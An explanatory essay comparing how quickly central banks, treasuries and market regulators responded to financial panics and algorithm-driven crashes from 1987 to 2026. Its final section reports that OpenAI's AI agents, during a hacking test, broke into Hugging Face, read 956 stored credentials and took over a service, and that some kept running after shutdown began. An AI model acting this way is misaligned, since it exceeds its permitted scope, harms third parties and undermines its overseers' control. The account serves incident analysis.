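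A promise can stop a panic, since people often withdraw their money only because they fear others will. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100. It has $10 in cash and loans that will bring in $95 as borrowers repay them, but only $60 if it sells them today. The bank can pay everyone if they wait, but if they all demand their money at once, it can raise only $70, and the last depositors in the queue get nothing. A depositor who expects a run therefore has a reason to join it. If a central bank offers to lend $90 against the loans, the bank can pay everyone, and depositors no longer have a reason to hurry.

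A central bank's promise to lend may calm people before it has lent anything. This doesn't work if borrowers will repay only $70 of what they owe, because then somebody has to bear a loss.

The Fed made such a promise after the crash of Monday, October 19, 1987. *The Federal Reserve's Response to the 1987 Market Crash* (Nygaard, 2019) reports that American share prices fell by 20 per cent that day, after falling 10 per cent the week before. Brokers and clearing houses needed credit to keep trading, and banks were reluctant to lend to them. Alan Greenspan, who had chaired the Fed for ten weeks, was flying to Dallas for part of the afternoon and learned how far the market had fallen only after landing. Before trading began on Tuesday, the Fed affirmed "its readiness to serve as a source of liquidity", according to the San Francisco Fed's *The October '87 Crash Ten Years Later* (1997).

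The New York Stock Exchange closed at 4 p.m. and reopened at 9:30 the next morning, and the Fed issued its statement within those 17½ hours. The statement probably helped, but it is hard to say how much of the recovery was due to it. The Fed also supplied cash and pressed banks to keep lending, share prices swung wildly on Tuesday, and several large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

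### The Fed and Congress in 2008

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy at about 1:45 a.m. on Monday, September 15, 2008. At 9 p.m. on Tuesday, 43 hours later, the Fed announced an $85 billion loan to AIG, a huge insurer that was running out of cash. AIG had told the New York Fed of its difficulties the previous Friday, about four days before the loan. The Fed used a power dating from the 1930s that, at the time, let it lend to almost any business in "unusual and exigent circumstances".

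The Treasury also acted quickly when it already had money it could use. On September 16, a large money market fund announced that its shares, which investors treated almost like cash, were worth less than a dollar each. Three days later the Treasury guaranteed such funds, using a reserve that Congress had created in 1934 to stabilise the dollar.

Buying the banks' bad mortgage assets required a new law. The Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, and the Fed's chair, Ben Bernanke, made the case for it to congressional leaders on the evening of September 18. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on September 29, and share prices fell by almost 9 per cent that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on October 1, and the House followed on October 3. President Bush signed it the same day, 15 days after the meeting with congressional leaders and 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy. By mid-October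 the Treasury had decided to invest in banks directly instead, and it made the first payments on October 28.

Congress had a harder decision than the Fed, which was making a secured loan to one company. The Treasury had asked Congress for up to $700 billion of public money in a three-page draft that provided for almost no oversight. Members used some of the two weeks to add controls.

Legislatures can also move faster than this when most members agree on the danger. Congress passed an emergency banking law in one day in March 1933, and in March 2020 it approved a $2 trillion relief package eight days after senators introduced the bill.

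The Fed's committees did not all recognise the crisis at the same time. On September 16, 2008, the day after Lehman failed, some officials were arranging the AIG loan while the committee that sets interest rates left its main rate at 2 per cent. Its members were still worried about inflation as well as growth. The committee cut the rate on October 8, together with five other central banks. It had the authority to do so in September, so the three-week delay came from its judgement of the situation.

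### March 2020

Investors normally buy US government bonds in a panic. In the week of March 9, 2020, as COVID-19 spread, so many investors sold them to raise cash that dealers could not absorb the sales. Tooze (2026) calls this near-collapse the most underrated shock in modern financial history in *"Apocalypse Now" in the Treasury Market?*

The Fed had already cut its main interest rate on March 3. On Thursday, March 12, it offered $1.5 trillion in short-term loans, but share prices fell by more than 9 per cent that day. Its rate-setting committee met on Sunday, March 15, instead of the following Tuesday and Wednesday as planned, cut rates almost to zero and announced at least $700 billion of bond purchases. Share prices fell another 12 per cent on Monday. On March 23 the Fed removed the limit on its purchases and said it would also support the market for company bonds.

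The Fed announced its first large purchase programme six days after the bond market began to seize up, and the unlimited version after 14 days. The first announcement was not enough, so counting only the days before it would overstate the Fed's speed.

The company bond programme shows that a credible promise can revive borrowing before a central bank buys anything. The Fed made its first purchase on May 12, seven weeks after the announcement. By then companies were borrowing heavily again, at much lower rates than in late March.

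### Five days in the gilt market

On Friday, September 23, 2022, the British government announced large tax cuts, and investors sold its bonds, known as gilts. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the next five days in a letter to Parliament.

The danger came from funds that used borrowed money to buy gilts for pension schemes. A fund that holds £100 of gilts and owes £50 has a cushion of £50. If gilt prices fall by 30 per cent, the cushion shrinks to £20, and the fund must then collect more money from its pension schemes or sell gilts. If many funds sell at once, prices fall further. Some funds pooled the money of many small schemes, whose trustees could not supply more within a few days.

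Fund managers first told the Bank of their worries on Friday. By Monday evening they were warning that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts in a short time, although investors normally traded only about £12 billion a day. On Tuesday morning yields, the returns that investors demand on bonds, fell slightly as prices rose, and the Bank heard that the funds might be able to sell in a more orderly way.

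The yield on 30-year gilts rose by 0.67 percentage points during Tuesday. Managers told the Bank that several funds would probably have to begin winding up the next day. Bank staff worked overnight with the Treasury, which agreed to cover any losses. The Bank announced its purchases late on Wednesday morning, and the yield fell by more than a percentage point that day.

The Bank took nearly four and a half days to recognize the problem if recognition came on Tuesday evening, or about a day less if Monday's warnings should have been enough. It took less than a day to decide what to do and announce it. The Bank could see gilt prices falling within minutes, but the prices did not show who would have to sell next. It learned that mostly by talking to fund managers.

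The Bank's purchases also gave pension trustees, who could not act as quickly, time to find more money. The Bank promised to buy gilts until October 14, initially up to £5 billion a day. It bought only £3.7 billion in its first six operations, but it had to expand the scheme on October 10 and 11, as Cunliffe (2022) told Parliament in a second letter.

Some industry experts doubted that pension funds had been close to a widespread collapse, according to Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told*. If they were right, the Bank prevented less damage than Cunliffe thought, but it responded just as quickly.

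### The weekend after Silicon Valley Bank failed

After trading closed on Wednesday, March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) disclosed a $1.8 billion loss and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion on Thursday and asked for another $100 billion on Friday. Regulators usually wait until a bank has finished business for the week before closing it, but they closed SVB on Friday morning because it could not have met withdrawals through the afternoon.

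At 6:15 p.m. on Sunday, the Treasury, the Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) announced that they would protect all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which regulators had closed that day. The law normally limited insurance to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that the Treasury secretary could make an exception if the FDIC and the Fed recommended it and after consulting the president. About a dozen people therefore had to agree. The Fed also offered to lend banks the face value of their bonds so that they would not have to sell the bonds at a loss.

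The announcement came four days after SVB disclosed its loss and just over two days after regulators closed it. It did not stop every run. The New York Fed identified runs at 22 banks on Friday and the following Monday, and some banks lost as much as 10 per cent of their assets in a day, according to The Daily Hodl's *Bank Runs Hit 22 US Lenders in 2023* (2024). First Republic Bank survived the month with help from other banks but failed on May 1.

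People often blame mobile phones for the speed of these runs. Measured in dollars per day, SVB's customers withdrew money on Thursday about 25 times as fast as Washington Mutual's did in 2008, when customers withdrew $16.7 billion over about ten days. Graham (2026) argues in *The FDIC should release more data on deposit behavior during bank runs* that business accounts used to be stable partly because moving them meant visiting a branch and waiting for payments to settle. Citing an FDIC study, Graham reports that business accounts at SVB, Signature and First Republic shrank by 36 to 60 per cent between March 7 and 17.

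But most people with a banking app did not run. Depositors whose money was fully insured generally stayed, and those with the largest uninsured balances were the most likely to leave, as Banking Dive reported from the same FDIC study. The New York Fed traced the runs at the 22 banks mainly to a small number of large payments by institutions. Phones and online banking let depositors withdraw money sooner, but that mattered most at banks where a few thousand well-connected companies had far more than $250,000 to lose. A bank with many small, insured depositors would be much less exposed to such a run.

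### Market closures as borrowed time

Officials prepared several of these responses while markets or payment systems were closed and the panic could not get much worse. The Fed prepared its 1987 statement while the stock exchange was closed for the night. In 2023, companies with money at other banks could give transfer instructions by phone on Saturday, but Fedwire, the Fed's system for large payments, was closed until Sunday evening.

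In winter, about 51 hours pass between the Friday close in New York and the Monday opening in Tokyo. In March 2023, officials in Washington made their announcement less than two hours before Tokyo's stock exchange opened. Response times that include a night or a weekend when markets were closed therefore overstate how well the same officials would cope with a process that never stopped.

USDC, a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar, trades at all hours, so it kept trading that weekend. The issuer had $3.3 billion at SVB, and on Saturday the token fell below 88 cents. It recovered after the authorities guaranteed the deposits, but anyone who sold on Saturday had already taken the loss.

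Regulators plan around weekends when they can. The FDIC prefers to find a buyer before it closes a bank, and to close it on a Friday. When a $5.9 billion Indiana bank failed on November 27, 2026, its 22 branches had the buyer's name on them by Saturday morning, according to *A $5.9 Billion Bank Failed on Black Friday* (Ehsan, 2026). In 2023, the FDIC needed 16 days to arrange the sale of most of SVB to the same buyer because it had had no time to prepare.

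Governments can also close banks and markets. President Roosevelt shut every American bank on March 6, 1933, and examiners used the following week to decide which ones could safely reopen. Depositors then brought their money back. Hong Kong closed its stock exchange for the rest of the week after the 1987 crash, and prices fell by a third on the day it reopened. A closure gives officials time, but it helps little if investors still want to sell when it ends.

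These pauses may become shorter. In 2024 the Fed proposed running Fedwire seven days a week. AI agents that move people's savings to whichever bank pays the most interest could also speed up withdrawals. However, Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and customers' inertia make a mass withdrawal unlikely soon. Rival AI systems would keep competing through weekends, so officials facing an opening between them could not count on such a pause.

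### The Treasury's bond purchases in August 2026

Yields on US government bonds rose after the Iran war began in late February 2026, as oil prices jumped and investors worried about government debt. The 10-year yield went from 3.97 per cent before the war to more than 4.7 per cent in August, according to the Associated Press' *An alarmed bond market gets the Trump administration to act again* (2026). Cox (2026) reported in *Treasury doubles debt buybacks as Bessent moves to steady bond market* that investors had been avoiding the longest bonds since late June.

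On August 19, the Treasury announced that it would raise the maximum size of its purchases of older long-term bonds from $2 billion to at least $4 billion per operation. It had published a smaller schedule two weeks earlier, according to National Mortgage News' *Bessent deploys debt buybacks in sign of concern over yield rise* (2026).

The 30-year Treasury yield fell by about 0.1 percentage points after the Treasury announced larger purchases, three weeks before they were due to start. Cox, Conlon and Leask (2026) reported in *Treasury yields rebound, wiping out the decline following Bessent's intervention* that most of the fall was gone by the next day. By August 21, the Treasury was promising still larger purchases, according to Euronews' *US Treasury vows bigger buybacks after bond yields erased relief rally* (2026).

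This announcement resembles the Bank of England's, but the sellers had different reasons for selling. Many British funds in 2022 had to sell at any price, so a temporary buyer could stop forced sales and falling prices from feeding each other. American investors in 2026 mostly wanted a higher return for lending to a government that owed $40 trillion, and a few billion dollars of purchases did not change that. The US Treasury also has to borrow or tax to pay for its purchases, whereas a central bank can create the money. The announcement may have taken seven or eight weeks partly because officials reasonably doubted that this was a panic.

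The table gives the time to each announcement, loan or law.

| Episode | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, 1987 | Stock exchange closes on Monday | Fed promises to supply cash | Under 17½ hours |
| AIG, 2008 | Lehman files for bankruptcy | Fed announces its loan | 43 hours |
| Rescue law, 2008 | Lehman files for bankruptcy | President signs the law | 18 days |
| US bonds, 2020 | Bond market begins to seize up | Fed announces large purchases | 6 days |
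| Gilts, 2022 | Government announces tax cuts | Bank of England announces purchases | 5 days |
| SVB, 2023 | Bank discloses its loss | Officials guarantee deposits | 4 days |
| US bonds, 2026 | Investors begin avoiding long bonds | Treasury announces larger purchases | 7 to 8 weeks |

### Databases of financial interventions

Several databases cover many interventions beyond these famous cases, but a median response time in days is hard to find, mainly because researchers built the databases to study what officials did rather than how quickly they did it.

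Metrick and Schmelzing's *Banking-Crisis Interventions Across Time and Space* (2021) presents the dataset that reaches furthest back, with 1,946 interventions in 20 categories, across 143 countries, from the Roman Empire to the present. The data are monthly, according to their slides for *Banking-Crisis interventions, 1257-2019* (2022), so the responses to the gilt crisis and to SVB's failure would both be recorded as taking zero months. The 2008 rescue law would be recorded as taking one month, but so would a loan made on October 1 to a bank that got into trouble on September 30.

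Records from the pandemic give more precise dates. *A global database on central banks' monetary responses to Covid-19* (Cantú, Cavallino and colleagues, 2021) lists announcements in 39 economies under five kinds of tool, such as interest rates and asset purchases. *Tracking Economic and Financial Policies During COVID-19* (Kirti, Liu and colleagues) covers about 5,500 announcements that 74 countries made in 2020, including those on tax and spending.

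The number of days from a common starting point, such as WHO's emergency declaration, to a country's first measure reflects both how fast the government acted and when the crisis reached it. Some countries had few infections and calm markets for weeks after others were in trouble. Kirti and colleagues also found that announcements of different kinds of policy were highly correlated, so the thousands of announcements represent fewer separate decisions.

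*Central banks as buyers of last resort* (Chavaz, Schrimpf and Smets, 2026) examines almost 100 purchase programmes that 22 central banks launched over the past 25 years. About two thirds clearly aimed to repair a market that had stopped working properly, and the rest aimed wholly or partly to stimulate the economy.

They found that central banks often bought quickly and in fairly small amounts but were slow to sell the assets. A substantial share of the programmes grew into long-lasting stimulus when the economy also weakened. They attribute this to officials finding it hard to tell a broken market from a justified fall in prices, and to the risk that doing too little may do more harm in the short term than doing too much. A central bank that acts before it is sure will sometimes intervene unnecessarily, and measuring its response time will not show whether the intervention was needed.

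Luc Laeven and Fabián Valencia's 2010 survey of banking crises since 1970 came closer to measuring speed. In earlier crises, governments typically introduced a comprehensive programme to rebuild banks' capital about a year after heavy central bank lending began. In the crises of 2007 to 2009, the two came at about the same time. Central banks can begin lending within hours, but rebuilding a bank's capital means deciding who will bear its losses, which often requires parliamentary approval.

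### Noticing the weakness behind a panic

The response times in the table are all measured from when trouble was already visible in the markets. The same institutions look much slower if we measure from when officials first had reason to worry about the underlying weakness.

*TIMELINE-Silicon Valley Bank and Fed supervisors* (Saphir, 2023) reports that a team of 20 Fed examiners took over supervision of SVB in the second half of 2021 and soon began to identify problems, but only in private. The bank failed more than a year later. A Federal Reserve review (2023) found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough about the problems they did find. The examiners' findings therefore did not lead to a decision until depositors forced one.

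The Bank of England had drawn attention to the gilt funds' borrowing in November 2018, nearly four years before the crisis. It did not regulate the funds, most of which were based abroad, so it worked with other regulators on monitoring them. It also tested whether large pension schemes could meet demands for cash on their derivatives if interest rates suddenly rose one percentage point. In September 2022, 30-year gilt yields rose 1.6 percentage points within days. According to Pensions Expert, Cunliffe told Parliament that the Bank had not stress-tested the funds themselves.

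These delays are common partly because a weakness does not force anyone to act by a particular date. In *Salient Crises, Quiet Crises*, Baron, Verner and Xiong (2019) used bank share prices from 46 countries between 1870 and 2016 to find periods of distress that historians had missed. Bank shares tended to fall sharply before panics, so investors often noticed losses before depositors ran. Some of these falls came without a panic, but lending and output still shrank substantially afterwards.

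A bank's underlying weakness also limits what a fast response can achieve. *Bank runs historically not a 'death sentence' for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that New York Fed economists studied more than 3,000 historical bank runs and found that a bank's finances predicted whether it would fail better than panic alone did. In the invented example above, a loan would save the bank whose borrowers will repay $95 but not the one whose borrowers will repay only $70. An official with one night to decide may not know which of the two is asking for help.

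Rescues can make later weaknesses more likely. GAO warns that protecting all deposits may lead banks and large depositors to take less care, because they expect the government to do it again. Lawmakers may also respond to a rescue by restricting emergency powers. In 2010, after the AIG loan, Congress barred the Fed from using its emergency powers to rescue a single company and required the Treasury secretary's approval for any emergency lending programme. According to *Banktoppens varning* (Stenlund, 2026), Pablo Hernández de Cos, the head of the Bank for International Settlements, credits fast central bank action with containing the crises of the past 20 years, but warns that high public debt could make such action more controversial.

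## Regulators and market crashes driven by trading algorithms

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about 36 minutes, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Officials had less time to respond than Truman took to approve a single regiment for Korea, and less than the night Bank of England staff had to prepare their bond purchases in 2022. Two American agencies were responsible for the markets involved. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures.

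### The Flash Crash minute by minute

The crash began in the E-mini, a contract traded electronically on a Chicago exchange that tracks the S&P 500 index of large companies' shares. Markets were already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, according to the joint report by SEC and CFTC staff quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010). The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

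That instruction could make a fall in prices self-reinforcing. Suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If other programs then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 80,000 a minute, the first program sells 7,200, although no new buyer has appeared.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These firms avoid holding large positions for long, and at about 2:41 they began to sell too. The price fell 3 per cent in four minutes. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

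By 2:45:28, traders had orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), chairman of CME Group, which runs the exchange, told a Senate committee that the price had just fallen 12.75 points, or more than 1 per cent, in about half a second, as traders sold 1,100 contracts. At that rate, the remaining buy orders would have lasted about another half second.

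The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds under a rule meant to stop such cascades. The E-mini reopened slightly higher and rose more than 40 points in three minutes, according to CME Group.

Many individual shares kept falling because the pause did not apply to them. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

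American exchanges had adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, but these did not halt trading on May 6. After 2:30 p.m., the rules required a halt only if the Dow Jones index fell 20 per cent, and it fell about 9 per cent.

### How a five-second pause could help

When prices are falling, each program can gain an advantage by selling before the others do. A pause in trading removes that advantage. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange can then reopen at a price that takes all of them into account.

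Suppose ten firms would each buy 500 contracts if they knew that others were buying too, but none wants to buy alone while the price is dropping a point every 40 milliseconds. During a pause in trading, all ten can place their orders before anyone trades, so the market reopens with orders to buy 5,000 contracts. Their programs can easily do this in five seconds, which is hardly long enough for a person to understand what is happening. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such pauses, with reopening procedures that exchanges have agreed on in advance.

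The pause may not have caused the recovery. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) found that published reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may therefore have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw, and returned once the labels made the delay visible. The paper presents this explanation as preliminary and allows that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

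### The dispute over causes

The joint report put most weight on the large sell order in an already nervous market. CME Group (2010) objected that the order made up less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes, and that the seller sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. But total sales included contracts that programs were passing among themselves, which weakens the objection. By net change in position, the order was the largest by any trader in the E-mini that year.

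Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse by selling ahead of slower traders, but did not cause it. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, suggest that trading between markets broke down. When the E-mini is cheaper than the equivalent shares, traders normally buy it and sell the shares, which brings in buyers from outside Chicago. If they stop, a large seller has to rely on buyers in the E-mini market alone.

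In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house near London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. A large false sell order can make other traders expect the price to fall. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 and admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including May 6, 2010 (CFTC, 2016). In January 2020 a judge gave him only a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government catch others (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

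Sarao's plea establishes that he manipulated the price that day, but not that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues had already concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused it. He placed them well away from the current price, and orders at that distance had little or no effect on later prices in their data. Aldrich and colleagues could not rule out that some trading program withdrew in response to his orders.

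### How long the regulators took

On the day of the crash, the SEC and CFTC issued a short statement promising to review unusual trading that had occurred "briefly this afternoon" (SEC, 2010), so the crash was over before the regulators first spoke. Five days later, *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th* (Chilton, 2010) still listed "What Happened?" as the first question for the CFTC to answer.

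| Step | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| First joint statement | May 6, 2010 | Same day |
| Preliminary report | May 18, 2010 | 12 days |
| SEC approves pauses for individual shares | June 10, 2010 | 35 days |
| Full report | September 30, 2010 | 147 days |
| SEC approves price limits for individual shares | May 31, 2012 | Just over 2 years |
| Price limits begin to apply | April 8, 2013 | Almost 3 years |
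| Brokers begin reporting to the new audit trail | June 22, 2020 | Just over 10 years |

The full report took nearly 6,000 times as long as the crash, but regulators changed the rules without waiting for it. In June, about three weeks after asking for public comments, the SEC (2010) approved rules requiring exchanges to pause trading in certain shares if the price moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes. It could approve them quickly because exchanges can pause trading without knowing why a price is moving. In September, the SEC extended the pauses to about a thousand large companies and some funds.

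The 2012 price limits replaced those pauses. According to the Retirement Income Journal, they bar trades more than a set percentage above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and that percentage is 5 per cent for the most heavily traded shares. If such a share has averaged $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. The limits would have prevented Accenture's one-cent trades. When the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, the exchanges pause trading in the share for five minutes.

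Most of these steps came after the emergency had ended, and regulators reasonably took time to consult the exchanges and test the rules. Because of the delay, a second crash in the first five weeks would have hit markets that still lacked the same protections, and smaller companies' shares stayed unprotected for longer.

### The audit trail

Staff needed months to reconstruct the crash, partly because each exchange kept its own records. Less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, to track every order in shares and options from when a customer placed it until it was executed or cancelled. Kirilenko and colleagues used E-mini data that timed trades only to the second, although the last sharp fall took half a second. After they published their first results, the CFTC shut off academics' access to such data.

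The SEC adopted a rule requiring the audit trail in July 2012, but the exchanges and the SEC spent years agreeing on its design, and people still disagree about who should pay for it. In July 2025 an appeals court threw out the SEC's funding plan, mainly because the agency had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The SEC opened a full review in April 2026. In November it proposed taking over the system from 29 exchanges and associations and running it with money from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public has until January 25, 2027, to comment.

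The audit trail works, and investigators can use it. But more than sixteen years after the crash that prompted it, the SEC is still deciding who should own it. Even a perfect audit trail would mainly shorten the investigation after a crash, because no official could read it fast enough to intervene during one.

### Later crashes

Over several days from July 27, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still had an old program, and customers' orders accidentally triggered it on August 1. While handling 212 small orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market and bought or sold more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes, according to the SEC. Knight lost over $460 million before its own staff stopped the system.

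Knight's staff had full authority to act and strong reason to hurry, but they seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes finding the fault. They made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. Finance Magnates reports that an internal system had sent 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them.

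The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010 and already in force, might have prevented the loss. It required brokers to have controls that would catch erroneous orders before they reached an exchange, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The SEC discovered only after the loss that Knight's controls were inadequate. Unlike the pause in Chicago, which the exchange's computers applied automatically, this rule relied on each firm to comply. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty more than fourteen months after the loss.

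Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on October 15, 2014, the yield on 10-year US government bonds fell 0.16 percentage points and rose back, with no news that could explain it. Trading continued throughout, so prices in a fast electronic market can recover without a halt. Five agencies published a joint report nine months later and found no single cause.

The new price limits had their first severe test on August 24, 2015, when American shares fell sharply at the opening after losses in China. The limits triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. One large S&P 500 fund fell 26 per cent, while the index fell only about 5 per cent. Traders usually close such a gap by buying the fund and selling the shares it holds. That morning, trading in many shares had not started or could pause at any moment, so traders could not be sure what the fund was worth or that they could complete both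 trades.

Critics argued that the pauses had therefore kept prices wrong for longer. Defenders could point out that no large company's shares sold for a cent, as some had in 2010. Both may be right, because a pause that protects one share can make it harder to price everything linked to it. A similar problem may have worsened a sudden fall in the British pound in October 2016. The Bank for International Settlements found that when a Chicago exchange paused trading in futures on the pound, some currency traders lost a price they relied on and pulled back. In January 2017, almost 17 months after the August 2015 crash, the SEC approved better procedures for reopening trading in shares after a pause.

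In the European crash of May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to an algorithm that began selling it in pieces. The trader cancelled the order after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion. By then Sweden's main share index had fallen as much as 8 per cent within minutes, though it soon recovered most of the loss. The software had displayed warnings, but the trader could dismiss them without reading them all.

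| Episode | Length of the worst phase | What stopped it | Time to official findings or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | 36 minutes | Probably a five-second automatic pause | 147 days |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | The firm's staff | 441 days |
| US government bonds, 2014 | 12 minutes | Prices recovered without a halt | 271 days |
| US shares, 2015 | About an hour | Disputed | About 4 months |
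| Europe, 2022 | Minutes | The trader who made the error | About 2 years |

No regulator intervened during any of these crashes, and it seems unlikely that one could have, since Knight's own staff needed 45 minutes to stop a system they controlled.

### Whether circuit breakers calm markets

A circuit breaker can also make people sell sooner. Suppose trading will stop for the day if prices fall 7 per cent, and they have already fallen 5 per cent. A fund that must raise cash today cannot risk waiting, so it sells now and pushes prices closer to the 7 per cent limit. Economists call this rush to sell, which is much like a bank run, the magnet effect.

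China seems to provide the clearest example. On January 4, 2016, it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when a main share index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the rest of the day when it fell 7 per cent. The index hit both limits that day. On January 7 it fell 5 per cent within 15 minutes, and after the halt it reached the 7 per cent limit within about two minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four days. The two limits were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to do so as soon as trading resumed.

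China's older daily price limits on individual shares, usually 10 per cent, seem to have worked better. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading from 2000 to 2011 tended to calm down as a share approached its limit, especially when the price was falling. The paper describes earlier evidence as conflicting, with some studies finding that limits delayed price changes or moved volatility to later days, and others finding no such harm.

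In the United States, falls of 7 per cent halted the whole market for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and brokers concluded that the halts had calmed trading and done no harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can know how trading would have gone without the halts. On March 16 shares still ended 12 per cent lower. *Critical Market Crashes*, a survey by the physicist Didier Sornette, points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. Countries that expect larger swings may adopt stricter rules, so this does not show that the rules caused the losses.

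The evidence better supports a limited role for circuit breakers. A short pause can help when buyers have stepped back briefly, as in the E-mini, but it cannot create buyers when investors have good reason to think shares are worth less, as they did when the pandemic began. An automatic rule can halt trading in either situation, so some halts will bring no benefit. This is tolerable if the halt lasts five seconds, but a day-long halt does more harm.

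### Writing rules before a failure

Most of these rules followed an earlier failure. Exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, the SEC approved pauses for individual shares after the Flash Crash of May 2010, and it changed the reopening procedures after August 2015. Each rule took effect within seconds in later crashes, but only on the kind of problem its designers had seen. The market access rule is a partial exception. The SEC proposed it in January 2010, before the Flash Crash, because regulators had noticed that some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges without any checks.

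Trading by AI agents gives regulators another chance to act early. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading systems built on large language models, describes flash crashes among such agents as plausible. Agents with similar training data may reason alike and build up the same positions, then try to sell them at the same time. If ten programs each had an independent 10 per cent chance of selling on a given morning, the chance of all ten selling would be one in ten billion. If all ten run on the same model and interpret the same news in the same way, it could be as high as one in ten.

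Trading programs have already reacted together to false news. In April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and American share prices fell about 1 per cent and recovered within minutes. Price limits would slow a larger fall of this kind without anyone having to check whether the news was true. They would do little about agents that built up the same risky position over several weeks, because no price would move far enough in five minutes to set off a pause.

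## How governments and companies have responded to AI incidents

Knight Capital's staff took 45 minutes to stop trading software that they controlled. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, took more than a week to stop some of its own AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. During a test of their hacking ability, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. This incident is better documented than most AI incidents because OpenAI and Hugging Face both published accounts and outside researchers investigated.

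### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to the technical report OpenAI later published, agents first got information out of Hugging Face's internal systems at 4:38 a.m. UTC on Saturday, July 11, and the intrusion continued until Monday. Hugging Face noticed it two to five days after it began and announced it on Thursday, July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). At the time, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it.

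In financial panics, weekends gave officials time to prepare while markets were closed, but the agents in this incident kept working through the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Its staff used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. They first tried commercial models, but safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so they switched to a model that anyone can download. They now advise other companies to have such a model ready before an attack.

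OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 p.m. on July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own systems. Staff began stopping the test 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored credentials and other secrets.

The next day, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and it told the public on July 21. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. But they later found one more version still running and stopped it on July 29.

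The table counts days from the break-in on July 11.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from break-in |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and going online | 46 before |
| June 27 | OpenAI staff investigate an alert and let the test continue | 14 before |
| July 5 | Staff shut down a service that agents had taken over | 6 before |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 5 |
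| July 19 | OpenAI begins stopping the test | 8 |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its agents were responsible | 10 |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training | 38 |
| August 26 | Outside researchers publish their findings | 46 |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | 128 |
| December 4 | News agencies report a European plan for formal investigations | 146 |

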